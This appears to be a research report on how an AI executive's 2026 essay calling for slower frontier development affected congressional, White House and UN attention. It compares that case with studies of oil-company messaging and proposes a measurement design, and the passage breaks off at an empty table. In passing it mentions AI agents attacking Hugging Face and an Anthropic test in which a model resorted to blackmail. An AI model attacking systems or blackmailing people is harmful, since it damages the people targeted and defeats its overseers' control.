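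Legislators were talking about AI constantly by then. Hale (2026), in *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'*, reported on 14 September that lawmakers wanted guardrails before the midterm elections in November. The remark in the headline is about who was giving the warning. Outside researchers had warned about AI for years, but the warning was apparently more alarming when it came from the people building it.

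Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) shows that little of this alarm was turning into law. John Thune, the Senate's Republican majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would get "any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, saw nothing ready for a vote. Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate commerce committee, wondered whether the two parties could agree. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day, three days after the essay appeared.

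Members had bills to promote, but they had written them earlier. One, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make large developers publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Another, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models. Roll Call's descriptions of the two bills don't mention embedded evaluators or a limit on the speed of progress. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, called for "independent testing" in a speech that Tuesday, but that is a common request, and OpenAI made a similar one that month.

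House Speaker Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could police themselves. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", he said, adding that they should slow down if they wanted to. The link to the essay was fairly plain even without a mention of it, because the heads of three AI companies had just said that they wanted to slow down. But Johnson used their willingness as a reason not to pass a law. Amodei had offered a voluntary commitment and asked governments to make it compulsory for others, and Johnson took up only the voluntary part.

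Johnson and Trump would probably have opposed new rules without the essay, but it gave Johnson a better argument. Johnson also warned that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium, and Trump had said the day before that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president.

### Whether to listen to Amodei

Two commentaries published on 17 September disagree about how officials should respond to an essay like this. Carson thinks Congress should listen. He argues that decisions about regulation have become harder to postpone now that the warnings come from researchers inside the leading laboratories and two of their chief executives, as well as from outsiders. He wants companies to be required by law to report serious incidents, including those in internal testing. He also wants guaranteed access for independent auditors, who would work with government examiners,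 and binding standards for high-risk tests inside companies.

Carson's request for auditors is close to Amodei's first step, but backed by a statute. Carson already ran a group that campaigns for AI rules, so he would surely have asked for auditors anyway, but the essay gave him a better source to cite.

The witnesses are less independent of one another than he suggests, since they were all reacting to the same incident and many had signed or endorsed the same letter. Still, they know things about unreleased models that outsiders do not, which is a good reason to question them in a hearing.

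Dave Karpf, who studies political communication and often dissects technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei means what he says. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that the person who wrote the plan should not set the pace. He says that every proposal in the essay would benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the government to impose on others, and that the company could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

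Karpf's most detailed criticism is of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. If they earn the same, the money will have to come from funders with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

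Karpf is a little unfair to the essay, because Amodei did ask governments to make the evaluators compulsory for other companies. But Karpf is right that until a government does so, Anthropic decides which evaluators to admit and on what terms. He and Carson both want the evaluators to have legal force. Amodei is obviously both an expert witness and an interested party, but they disagree about which of the two officials should treat him as.

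Karpf also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could be more aggressive in holding companies liable for harm. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws, and they suspect that the firms' finances are the real reason for the slowdown. None of these critics wanted the essay to guide policy, but they spent that week writing about its subject, which would count as a success for Amodei under agenda-setting theory.

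### Two speeches at the United Nations

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also said that his government would now call AI "super intelligence" because the name was more accurate and "sounds much better", according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about global warming.

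*Trump says he's renaming AI to 'super intelligence'* (Jira, 2026) reports that Trump and the White House had asked people on X and Truth Social to choose among alternative names for AI. The new name may therefore not have come from AI companies, although Altman and Mark Zuckerberg had built whole essays around "superintelligence". Amodei is an unlikely source in any case, because he has preferred the term "powerful AI". In the executives' essays, "superintelligence" means a future system far more capable than people. Trump uses the word for all AI, including the kind already on people's phones, so in his usage it no longer carries a warning.

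The change will undermine a good deal of future research. A week later, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use the new term, so the term will appear more often in official documents whatever officials believe about the risks.

The next day Amodei and Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that three companies were at the briefing. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, also appeared. Amodei told the council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. In his next sentence he said of Anthropic, "we believe we have the best track record in the industry" for preventing such risks, an unusually close pairing of the danger and indispensability frames.

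An invitation to speak to foreign ministers is high-level policy attention, although the council may have planned its session before 12 September. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) also reported that both companies had released new models since their calls to pace frontier development. The releases do not strictly violate Amodei's proposal, which allows continued progress, but they gave sceptics an easy example.

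The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the council that AI companies themselves admit catastrophic risks, and used this to support his call for governments to license the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Licensing is not one of Amodei's three steps. Similarly, members of the House of Lords quoted Anthropic's warnings in January to support a moratorium that the company had not requested.

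More than 20 national leaders had called for binding safety measures before that week's meetings, but neither the United States nor China signed. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on a global framework for AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). By then the essay was one of many sources for the idea, and the 20 governments are more likely to have influenced Guterres than one chief executive.

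### The China hotline and the White House accord

Two moves by the Trump administration come closest to what Amodei had asked for. In one, during a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) describes the accompanying talks. Amodei later applauded the hotline in a footnote.

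The timing fits his third step, but diplomats usually prepare a state visit for months, and staff had asked for international cooperation in their July letter. A hotline for incidents is also an obvious response to the incident at Hugging Face. Trump could support it while rejecting international regulation, because a hotline does not restrict how either country builds AI.

The other step is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

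The outside evaluators are the best evidence that the essay influenced the American government. Amodei writes that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his own, though he is not a neutral judge. But outside evaluation was already familiar, since METR and Redwood Research had just investigated the Hugging Face incident. Amodei also signed the accord, so if the idea did come from Anthropic, the company may have passed it on in talks with officials who had not read the essay.

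The signatories also left out most of what he wanted from the government. They did not promise to slow down, and the accord only vaguely mentions future laws or regulations. Basu sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei told reporters it was "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Like Johnson two weeks earlier, the administration treated the companies' voluntary promises as the policy.

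### Part 2 and its reception

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned from companies to Congress. Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the development of the most advanced models. He added that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

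He is more open in this essay about Anthropic's place in the argument. He uses the indispensability frame, writing that a company can pull the rest of the industry towards safety more strongly when it leads. He also admits the main objection to this frame, that leading speeds up the whole field.

He also explains how he thinks hiring spreads this influence. When recruits join because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, his messages may change rival firms through the job market without help from reporters or officials.

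The inevitability frame appears again in a weaker form. Amodei says the risks depend on people's choices, which contradicts the frame, but he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". This leaves readers a choice only about how fast AI is developed.

In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published the next day in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that his proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". The magazine tagged the article "Lobbying", although an essay on a public website is not legally a lobbying contact. Her judgement carries some weight because Republicans controlled both chambers, but one day was too soon to know how members of Congress would respond. Stronger evidence of a cool response is that Amodei was still offering "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" eleven weeks after the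 first essay.

### What the essay probably changed

Attention to AI risk was very high in Washington that autumn, but most of the rise seems to have come before the essay. The Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation are enough to explain it. Amodei probably helped keep the subject in the news longer and shift the question from whether AI was dangerous to whether companies should slow down. OpenAI's promise about evaluators looks like a direct result, and the evaluators in the White House accord may be an indirect one.

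Anthropic's coming share offering makes the essay's effect harder to isolate. Whether or not the offering influenced Amodei's motives, it made anything the company published bigger news. Reporters also obtained the prospectus in late September and quoted its warning about existential risk. An official who knew by October that Anthropic feared a catastrophe could have learned it from the essay, the prospectus, Coxon or the Security Council.

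Congress passed no law in response to the essay, but it would be just as hasty to conclude from this that the essay failed. When Amodei published it, the House had only four working days left before the elections, and the President and the Speaker opposed new rules. Many Democrats were already talking about dealing with AI in 2027 if they won a majority. The essay could still affect a law that year in ways nobody can see yet.

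We can't know what would have happened that autumn if Amodei had not written the essay. Most of the events would probably have happened anyway, including the alarm in Congress, the bills and perhaps the summons to the White House, but that is a guess based on a single case. The case may also be atypical, because people will study it for the essay's fame, while executives publish many essays that neither Altman nor the Speaker of the House ever answers.

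The papers behind the White House accord would probably help more than reading more speeches in judging whether the essay influenced it. If officials had included outside evaluators in their first draft, before the companies commented, then somebody in government had already picked up the idea, perhaps from the essay. If the clause first appeared in Anthropic's comments, the company got it in by negotiating, and the essay may not have been needed.

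## How the effects of corporate messages were measured in other fields

Researchers seldom see the drafts and memos that could show, for example, who put outside evaluators into the White House accord, but the oil industry is an exception. In 2015 InsideClimate News published internal Exxon documents on climate change, and two Harvard researchers later compared them with the company's advertising. Researchers could apply the methods of that study and four others, two of them also about oil companies, to AI.

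### What the oil companies knew and what they advertised

*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compares what ExxonMobil told the public with what it told its managers and other scientists. It draws on 187 documents, including 36 advertorials from the New York Times. Advertorials are paid adverts that look like opinion articles. They let a company control the words, as it does on its own blog, while reaching the newspaper's readers.

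For each document, the researchers recorded whether it accepted that climate change is real and caused by people, cast doubt on this, did both or took no position. One of the two researchers coded every document. As a check, both separately coded 36 randomly chosen documents, and they agreed on the overall position of 89 percent of them.

| Kind of document | Dates | Number | Took a position | Of those, accepted human-caused warming |
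|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 1982–2014 | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 1977–1995 | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications, such as reports and speeches | 1980–2014 | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 1989–2004 | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 expressed doubt. In one of these, from 1997, Mobil called climate science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". Two years earlier, Mobil had helped write an internal primer that rejected the arguments of climate contrarians.

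The study's main weakness is that nearly all the internal documents in the table come from before 1990, when a careful scientist could still doubt that warming had begun, while nearly all the advertorials come from later. Supran and Oreskes therefore did not count doubts expressed up to 1990 that warming was real, or doubts expressed up to 1995 that people caused it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, reached those two conclusions in those years. If the doubts are counted, 61 percent of the internal documents with a position contained both acceptance and doubt of human-caused warming, and only 17 percent contained acceptance alone.

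The internal papers discussed both the warming and the uncertainty, while the advertorials mostly presented the uncertainty. Comparing documents from the same year gives better evidence that the company misled people, because the science had not changed between them. In 2004 an ExxonMobil scientist published a paper on disposing of carbon dioxide as a way to limit climate change. That year ExxonMobil wrote in an advertorial that Europe's record summer heat "does not confirm a warming world".

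According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, ExxonMobil vice president Vijay Swarup complained that the researchers had read only a tiny share of the advertorials, from a collection compiled by the campaign group Greenpeace. He also said that they had compared Mobil's advertorials with Exxon's internal papers, although the two companies did not merge until 1999. The second complaint is serious, because differences between two separate companies' statements do not show that either company contradicted itself.

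*Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) argued that most of the advertorials were not about climate change, and cited a 1983 Mobil report which warned that public concern about the greenhouse effect might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. For a follow-up, Supran and Oreskes searched the newspaper's archive themselves and examined 1,448 adverts. Of the 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72 percent expressed doubt. So did 12 of the 16 that the merged company ran between 2000 and 2004, which largely answers Swarup's criticism. The Rockefeller Family Fund supported the original study, and ExxonMobil paid for the critical review that Swarup cited.

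### One advertorial, tested on readers

Comparing documents cannot show whether anyone believed the advertorials. Mobil thought they worked. *Corporate promotion and climate change* (Brulle, Aronczyk and Carmichael, 2019) quotes a 1982 evaluation in which the company claimed that the New York Times had moved towards its position on at least seven energy issues. But Mobil was judging its own programme, and the newspaper's position might have shifted for other reasons, such as the oil shortages of the 1970s.

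Cooper and Nownes (2004), in *Money well spent?*, tested a real ExxonMobil advertorial from the New York Times on readers. They used a pretest-posttest control group design, in which people answer questions twice and only some of them see the advertorial in between. In an invented example, the advertorial's readers raise their rating of an issue's importance from 5 to 6.5 on a ten-point scale, while the control group's rating rises from 5 to 5.5. The control group's increase might come from the day's news or from answering the same question twice, so the researcher subtracts it and attributes the remaining one point to the advertorial.

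Cooper and Nownes found that the advertorial substantially raised the importance people gave to the issue but did not change what they thought of ExxonMobil. Agenda-setting theory would predict this pattern. The finding also suggests that a company can draw attention to an issue without making itself look better, which would be a poor result for a firm using the indispensability frame.

The advertorial had more effect on people who trusted the media, perhaps because some of their trust in the newspaper carried over to the company. If so, an AI executive's essay might persuade more people as a newspaper column than on a personal website, though nobody seems to have tested this.

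The main weakness is that the experiment used one advertorial, whereas Mobil and then ExxonMobil ran one every Thursday from 1972 to 2001. Brulle and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which repeated exposure to carefully written messages shifted support for policies. The effect of a single reading is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a long campaign, a limitation that also applies to Hoes and Gilardi's study of headlines.

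### News outlets that let researchers choose the week

An experiment on individual readers also leaves out the conversations that follow a news story. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, measured those conversations by persuading news outlets to give up control of only the publication date. They spent nearly five years recruiting 48 mostly small American outlets, and 33 took part in the main experiments.

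For each experiment, the researchers chose one of eleven policy areas, such as immigration, jobs or climate. Between two and five outlets volunteered, agreed on a subject within that area and each planned an article. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose one for the articles to run. The journalists decided what to write and could withdraw beforehand.

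Editors normally run more stories about immigration when people are already talking about it, so coverage and conversation rise together whichever comes first. Random timing removes this problem, because if people talk more about immigration in the randomly chosen weeks, the articles are the likely reason. But anybody in the country might see the articles, so the researchers had to compare whole weeks instead of groups of people, and each experiment, with all its negotiation, yields only one comparison.

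The articles produced about 13,166 additional Twitter posts in the policy area over the week. King and colleagues report this as a 62.7 percent increase, but they compare the whole week's additional posts with one ordinary day's posts. Compared with an ordinary week's posts, the increase is about 9 percent. That is still a lot for about three small outlets, and the increase was similar across political parties, regions and sexes.

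The number of posts measures how much people talked, which is closer to agenda setting than to persuasion. The articles had to be publishable in either week, so the outlets could not use breaking news, whereas much of what AI companies publish accompanies a new model or an incident. The effect also may not grow with the size of the outlet. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four later experiments with a major outlet, on subjects including crime and the economy, and describes the influence of such outlets as limited.

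When editors won't cooperate with an experiment, researchers look for accidents that work like random assignment. In a talk about the study, King (2019) gave the example of a hill that blocks a new television tower's signal from some places. Researchers can compare those places with neighbours that received the broadcasts. The internet has few such barriers, since anyone can open an executive's essay on the day it appears.

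### What it means for one series to predict another

Researchers can't randomly assign the topics Congress discusses, so Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, relied on timing. They collected every tweet that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014 and used software to sort the tweets into 100 topics. They then tracked how much attention each topic got from legislators, each party's supporters, people who follow politics closely and a random sample of American Twitter users. Earlier studies had mostly used monthly polls, which are too infrequent to show whose attention changed first.

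Suppose a researcher wants to guess how many tweets legislators will send about student loans tomorrow. Her guesses are off by 10 tweets on average when she uses only the legislators' own recent tweets, and by 8 when she adds the public's recent tweets. The public's tweets must then contain information about what legislators will do next that the legislators' own tweets lack. In this case, statisticians say that the public's tweets predict the legislators' tweets.

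She also has to test the reverse, whether legislators' tweets improve her guesses about the public. If they hardly do, the public is leading and the legislators are following. Vector autoregression, the technique Barberá and colleagues used, makes these comparisons for several groups at once and in every direction.

The study found that legislators were more likely to follow the public's attention than to lead it, even after accounting for the influence of the news. Legislators responded most to their own party's supporters and somewhat less to people who follow politics closely. It found little sign that they responded to the general public. The news media often led the political agenda. If this holds for AI, a company that wants a senator's attention would do better to interest the senator's supporters, or the reporters they read, than to win over the average voter.

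But one event can predict another without causing it. Sales of school uniforms predict the start of term very well because parents plan ahead and buy them in the weeks before schools reopen. Companies plan ahead too. If Altman timed "The Intelligence Age" to come out before the United Nations debate, as Siegler guessed, then the essay came before the speeches without causing them.

A third event can also make one group seem to lead another when it does not. Suppose that activists and legislators both learn on Monday that a court will rule on Thursday. The activists tweet at once, while the legislators wait for the ruling. The activists' tweets predict the legislators', though both groups are reacting to the court. Barberá and colleagues call their analysis descriptive because they cannot rule out causes they did not measure.

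The study is also limited to the 100 topics that the software found in legislators' tweets, so it would miss a subject that the public discussed and Congress ignored. If the same procedure had been used on legislators' tweets from a few years ago, it might have found no topic on superintelligence, and then it could not have shown who raised the subject first.

Who leads also seems to depend on which groups are compared. *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting* compared politicians, parties and newspapers on four issues and found that each mostly led and followed the others to a similar degree, except on the environment, where parties led the newspapers.

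### Oil advertising after Congress paid attention

Brulle and colleagues also studied timing, but they asked what makes companies advertise. They added up what five major oil companies spent each year from 1986 to 2015 on adverts that promoted the company itself, rather than its products or its position on a particular law. In 2015 dollars, the average rose from $35 million a year before 1997 to more than $200 million a year after 2008, with a peak of $315 million in 2010.

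The researchers compared this spending with the number of hearings, bills and similar items on climate change in Congress, and with the number of news stories about it. Two things that grow over thirty years will look related even if they have nothing to do with each other, as oil advertising and mobile phone ownership would, so the researchers compared changes from one year to the next. They also matched each change in spending with the previous year's change in attention, because a cause should come before its effect. Each step removed one year of data, which left 28.

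Each additional hearing, bill or similar item in Congress was associated with about $680,000 more in advertising spending the following year, and each additional news story with about $150,000 more. Public concern about climate change and the publication of major scientific reports were not significantly related to spending. Attention in Congress and in the news rose and fell so closely together that the researchers could not include both in the same model, so they cannot tell which one the companies were responding to.

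In this study, attention predicts company messages, whereas critics of AI companies usually claim the reverse. The study does not test whether advertising in one year predicts attention in the next. Brulle and colleagues explain that 28 years are too few for vector autoregression, the technique that can test both directions. With so few years, a single unusual one can also strongly affect the result. Spending peaked in the year of BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which gave one of the five companies an obvious reason to advertise. The researchers controlled for the size of spills, but that may not capture everything about such a disaster.

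Brulle has gone further in public, saying that the analysis, combined with earlier research, shows that the campaigns aim specifically to change what voters and politicians believe about climate change (Brown University, 2019). The timing fits that aim, but it would also fit companies that only wanted to repair their image after a year of bad press. The industry's reputation did not significantly predict spending, which somewhat supports Brulle's claim, though the researchers admit that their measure of reputation is limited.

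### Where AI differs

The oil companies played down the danger of their product, whereas some AI companies stress the danger of theirs. Supran and Oreskes could therefore look for a single pattern of concern in private and reassurance in public. Critics accuse AI companies of both hiding dangers and exaggerating them. If executives exaggerate to impress investors, their internal documents should describe less danger than their public essays, and if they are hiding something, the documents should describe more. A researcher would have to say beforehand which pattern counts as misleading, because otherwise almost any gap between the documents and the essays would seem to confirm one of the accusations.

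There is also no agreed standard for judging AI companies' public statements about risk. Supran and Oreskes could treat doubt about human-caused warming as unreasonable after 1995 because the IPCC had settled the point. No scientific body has settled how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and researchers' estimates vary widely. Comparing texts could still show that a company told two audiences different things, but showing which audience it misled would be much harder.

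Some of the oil companies' language nevertheless resembles that of AI companies. Supran and Oreskes found that the advertorials came to treat the continued dominance of fossil fuels as inevitable. Their later paper, *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021), describes a "Fossil Fuel Savior" frame that relied on talk of climate "risk" and consumer "demand". From 2005 onwards, 15 advertorials at least implicitly accepted human-caused warming. Of these, 13 used the word "risk", but none said outright that people were causing the warming.

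A company can talk about risk all the time and still avoid stating the danger plainly. Counting the word "risk" in AI companies' posts would not distinguish Hubinger's remark that AI could kill all humans from a sentence about managing risks responsibly. These probably have different effects on a reader, so a codebook would need separate categories for them.

The lack of internal documents is a bigger obstacle. The Exxon papers date from 1977 to 1995 and became widely known in 2015, 20 to 38 years later. Researchers studying AI companies have some leaked OpenAI emails and a few accounts from former staff. Anthropic's prospectus lets them compare the company's public and legal texts, but lawyers wrote it for outsiders to read, so it is a poor substitute for a private memo.

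Advertising budgets would also be a poor measure of AI companies' messages, because an essay on a personal website costs almost nothing to publish. Only four years have passed since OpenAI released ChatGPT, so yearly figures like those Brulle and colleagues used would give a researcher four data points. Daily or weekly counts, which social media make possible, would give hundreds. But a few large events, such as the attack on Hugging Face, probably account for much of the movement in those counts, and counting more often does not add to the number of events.

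## A design for measuring the effect on AI policy attention

Most of the steps between a company's essay and a senator's speech leave dated text, so a research team could begin with public records. No published study seems to have linked these records for AI. The team would collect the texts, code them for frames and estimate the effect in two ways. It could then run an experiment if news outlets or legislators agreed to take part. The team should register its rules and predictions before looking at what happened after any essay, because with four frames and several outcomes, some result is likely to look significant by chance.

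### The texts

The team would first fix a list of companies, perhaps the six that signed the White House accord in September 2026, and collect everything they have published since January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release. The collection would have to cover safety reports, policy papers, podcast transcripts, job adverts and executives' essays, including posts that drew no attention. The team would also need archived copies, because companies edit and delete pages, and the hour of publication, because an essay published in the afternoon cannot have caused a news story from that morning.

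A study of news coverage could follow Anthis and colleagues, who searched a worldwide collection of English-language newspapers for terms related to AI. They found 530,445 articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and kept 371,312 after removing very short and badly scanned texts. They analysed only the words within two sentences of a search term, an average of 84 words out of 789. This keeps the text on the subject, but someone tracing a company's phrase would need the whole article, because a columnist may use the phrase several paragraphs after mentioning AI. Their collection of tweets ends on 20 April 2023, shortly before Twitter closed the service that supplied them. A team that wants a ten-year series should therefore prefer legislators' press releases and speeches to any one social network.

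Hearing transcripts need to be split by speaker, because if a chief executive warns a committee about extinction, the transcript contains the danger frame even if no senator takes it up. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of exchanges from congressional hearings, separates questions from answers, so a researcher can count only the legislators' words. Researchers can also use records from other countries. Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) assembled speeches on AI from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore's parliament and the Swiss Federal Assembly.

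Bills are a poor main outcome because so few concern AI. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports a scan of 82,967 bills from the 114th Congress, which began in 2015, to the current one. Only 558 had titles about AI, and 14 of those became law. A title search also misses AI clauses inside larger bills, such as the annual defence bill. The team could count bills as a secondary measure, but 14 laws are too few to estimate much from.

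Polls come too rarely for weekly analysis. The team could pay a survey firm to ask 1,000 people each month how worried they are about AI and which executives' essays they have come across. The second question is needed because the regular polls leave it out.

### A codebook for the four frames

Coders need rules that exclude near misses as well as rules that include clear cases. The table gives a starting point, with invented sentences.

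| Frame | A passage counts if it states or clearly implies that | Example that counts | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inevitability | Advanced AI will arrive whatever society chooses | "Someone will build this, so we can only choose who" | "We expect to release a stronger model next year" |
| Abundance | Advanced AI will bring very large, widely shared benefits | "Within a decade everyone could live as the rich do now" | "Our model halves the time it takes to write a report" |
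| Danger | Advanced AI could cause catastrophe | "A system like this could kill millions of people" | "We take safety seriously" |
| Indispensability | A good outcome depends on one firm, or a few, leading | "If we fall behind, nobody careful will be in charge" | "We lead the market in coding tools" |

Keywords would not separate these cases. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) describes an article that mentions both AI and a "threat", but the threat came from government action against universities, and AI appeared only in a phrase about its beneficial use. The study counts an article only if it connects an AI system or its use to an actual or possible harm. The danger frame needs a stricter rule, because most harms are not catastrophes.

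For each passage, coders would also record who is speaking and whether the speaker asserts the frame, rejects it or reports somebody else's view. A legislator who says "AI is not inevitable" is paying attention to the inevitability frame without accepting it. The indispensability rule counts only explicit statements, so it would miss the implicit claims of indispensability that Barkett finds in what executives leave out. This is a limitation, but two coders are unlikely to agree on what an omission implies.

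A passage of about three lines is a sensible unit for coding. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* coded 15 hours of Senate testimony in passages of one to six lines, most of them about three, because single sentences often carry too little of an argument. Two people would separately code the same 900 passages, 300 each from companies, news and officials. The team would publish kappa, a measure of agreement between coders that corrects for chance, for each frame and each kind of text. It should calculate kappa before the coders discuss their disagreements, since discussion can hide a vague coding rule. In Birhane and colleagues' study, two readers initially gave identical answers for only 21 of 100 articles. If a frame scores below about 0.6, the team should rewrite its rule and test it on new passages, or drop the frame.

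### Checking the language model

Several hundred thousand articles are too many to read by hand, so a language model would have to code most of them. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how much this can distort a study. They repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, then checked whether statistical tests on the models' labels gave the same answers as tests on human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, and the smallest about half the time. For frame classification, one of the hardest tasks, the figure exceeded 65 percent with some models and settings. The most common mistake was missing a real difference.

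Models have improved a great deal since then, and Baumann and colleagues found that better models make fewer such errors. They also found that even accurate models went wrong when a result was close to the threshold for significance, where error rates approached 70 percent. The effects of a single essay will often be close to that threshold. In their study, using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to about 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers combined human and model labels without a correction. Corrections exist, but they make a study miss more real effects.

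The team could therefore have people code every official statement in the weeks around an important essay, which may be only a few hundred passages, and use their labels for the main test. The model would code the long series. The team would choose the model, its version and the prompt in advance, and compare its answers with human labels separately for company posts, news and speeches, because a model that recognized the danger frame easily in blog prose but often missed it in the formal language of a hearing would make officials seem less interested than they were.

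A model can score texts consistently without measuring what the researcher intends. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a model score 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on AI, five times each, for how concerned the writers were about safety. The five sets of scores agreed almost perfectly, but their correlation with the same organizations' answers to a survey question on safety was only 0.03. The model may have measured how much a text talks about safety rather than how much its writer worries about it. How much a text talks about safety is the useful measure for a study of public messages, but the team could not use it as evidence of what companies believe. Business associations sounded more concerned in their submissions than in their survey answers.

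### Following a phrase

Many people use the same frames, so a senator may use the danger frame without having seen a company's version of it. A distinctive phrase is better evidence of a company's influence. For each company text, the team would list unusual strings of three or more words and search the whole archive for earlier uses. It would discard any phrase that somebody else had already published. For example, the staff letter of July 2026 had already published the idea of pacing the frontier. The team would then search for the remaining phrases in later news, and after that in official speech, and record who used each phrase, when, and whether they named the company.

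Some phrases will spread by chance or because they are good, so the count needs a baseline. The team could use the same rules to choose phrases from essays by academics and campaign groups, matched by month and subject. If 4 percent of both sets of phrases reached a legislator, companies would have no special advantage, at least in wording. Researchers can also compare the text of bills. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes earlier work that looked for similar passages and reused model language across AI bills.

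Matching exact phrases gives a lower limit on influence. The Bishop of Hereford's account of Anthropic's blackmail test probably shares no phrases with the company's report, although the story clearly began there.

### A weekly regression

The first estimator uses all the company texts. For each frame, the team would fit this equation to weekly data:

P(t) = α + φ·P(t−1) + β·C(t−1) + γ·N(t−2) + δ₀·E(t) + δ₁·E(t−1) + u(t)

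- t is the week.
- P(t) is policy attention, the number of legislators' statements that use the frame per 1,000 statements on any subject, so that a recess does not look like a loss of interest.
- P(t−1) is the same figure one week earlier.
- C(t−1) is company output, the number of company passages that used the frame in the previous week.
- N(t−2) is news coverage, the number of articles that used the frame in the week before that.
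- E(t) and E(t−1) are 1 if an outside event from a list made in advance, such as a serious AI incident, fell in that week or the week before, and otherwise 0.
- α is the level of attention when everything else is zero.
- φ is how much of one week's attention carries over to the next.
- β is the quantity of interest, the change in attention that goes with one more company passage the week before.
- γ, δ₀ and δ₁ are the corresponding changes for news and events.
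- u(t) is whatever the equation fails to explain.

If β were 0.1, then 20 extra company passages in one week would go with two more statements per 1,000 in the next.

The equation controls for news from week t−2 because that coverage came before the company's text, so the team can use it to check whether the subject was already popular. Reporters may write about the frame in week t−1 because a company published that week, and officials may then read their coverage. Controlling for week t−1 would remove the route that most people think company messages take. The team could fit the equation a second time with N(t−1) added. If β fell sharply, that would suggest that the message travelled through the press, though shared events could produce the same fall.

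The team should also estimate the equation in reverse, with company output on the left and the previous week's policy attention on the right. If attention predicts company output better than output predicts attention, companies are mostly responding to Washington. A weekly equation will miss a reaction that lasts only a few days, so the team also needs a way to study individual essays.

### An event study in invented numbers

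An event study compares what happened after a text with what would probably have happened without it. The excess is

X = Σ [Y(t) − Ŷ(t)], added up over days t = 0 to k−1

where X is the total number of extra mentions, Y(t) is the number of mentions observed on day t, Ŷ(t) is the number expected on that day without the text, day 0 is the day of publication and k is the number of days studied. Everything depends on how the team works out Ŷ(t).

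Suppose an executive publishes an essay early on a Monday calling for slower AI development, and that same morning news breaks that an AI system has broken into a hospital's computers. The team counts legislators' statements about slowing AI down. As a comparison, it also counts their statements about AI and hacking, which the incident should increase but the essay should not. All the numbers in the table are invented.

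| Statements per day, Monday to Friday | Two weeks before | One week before | Week of the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
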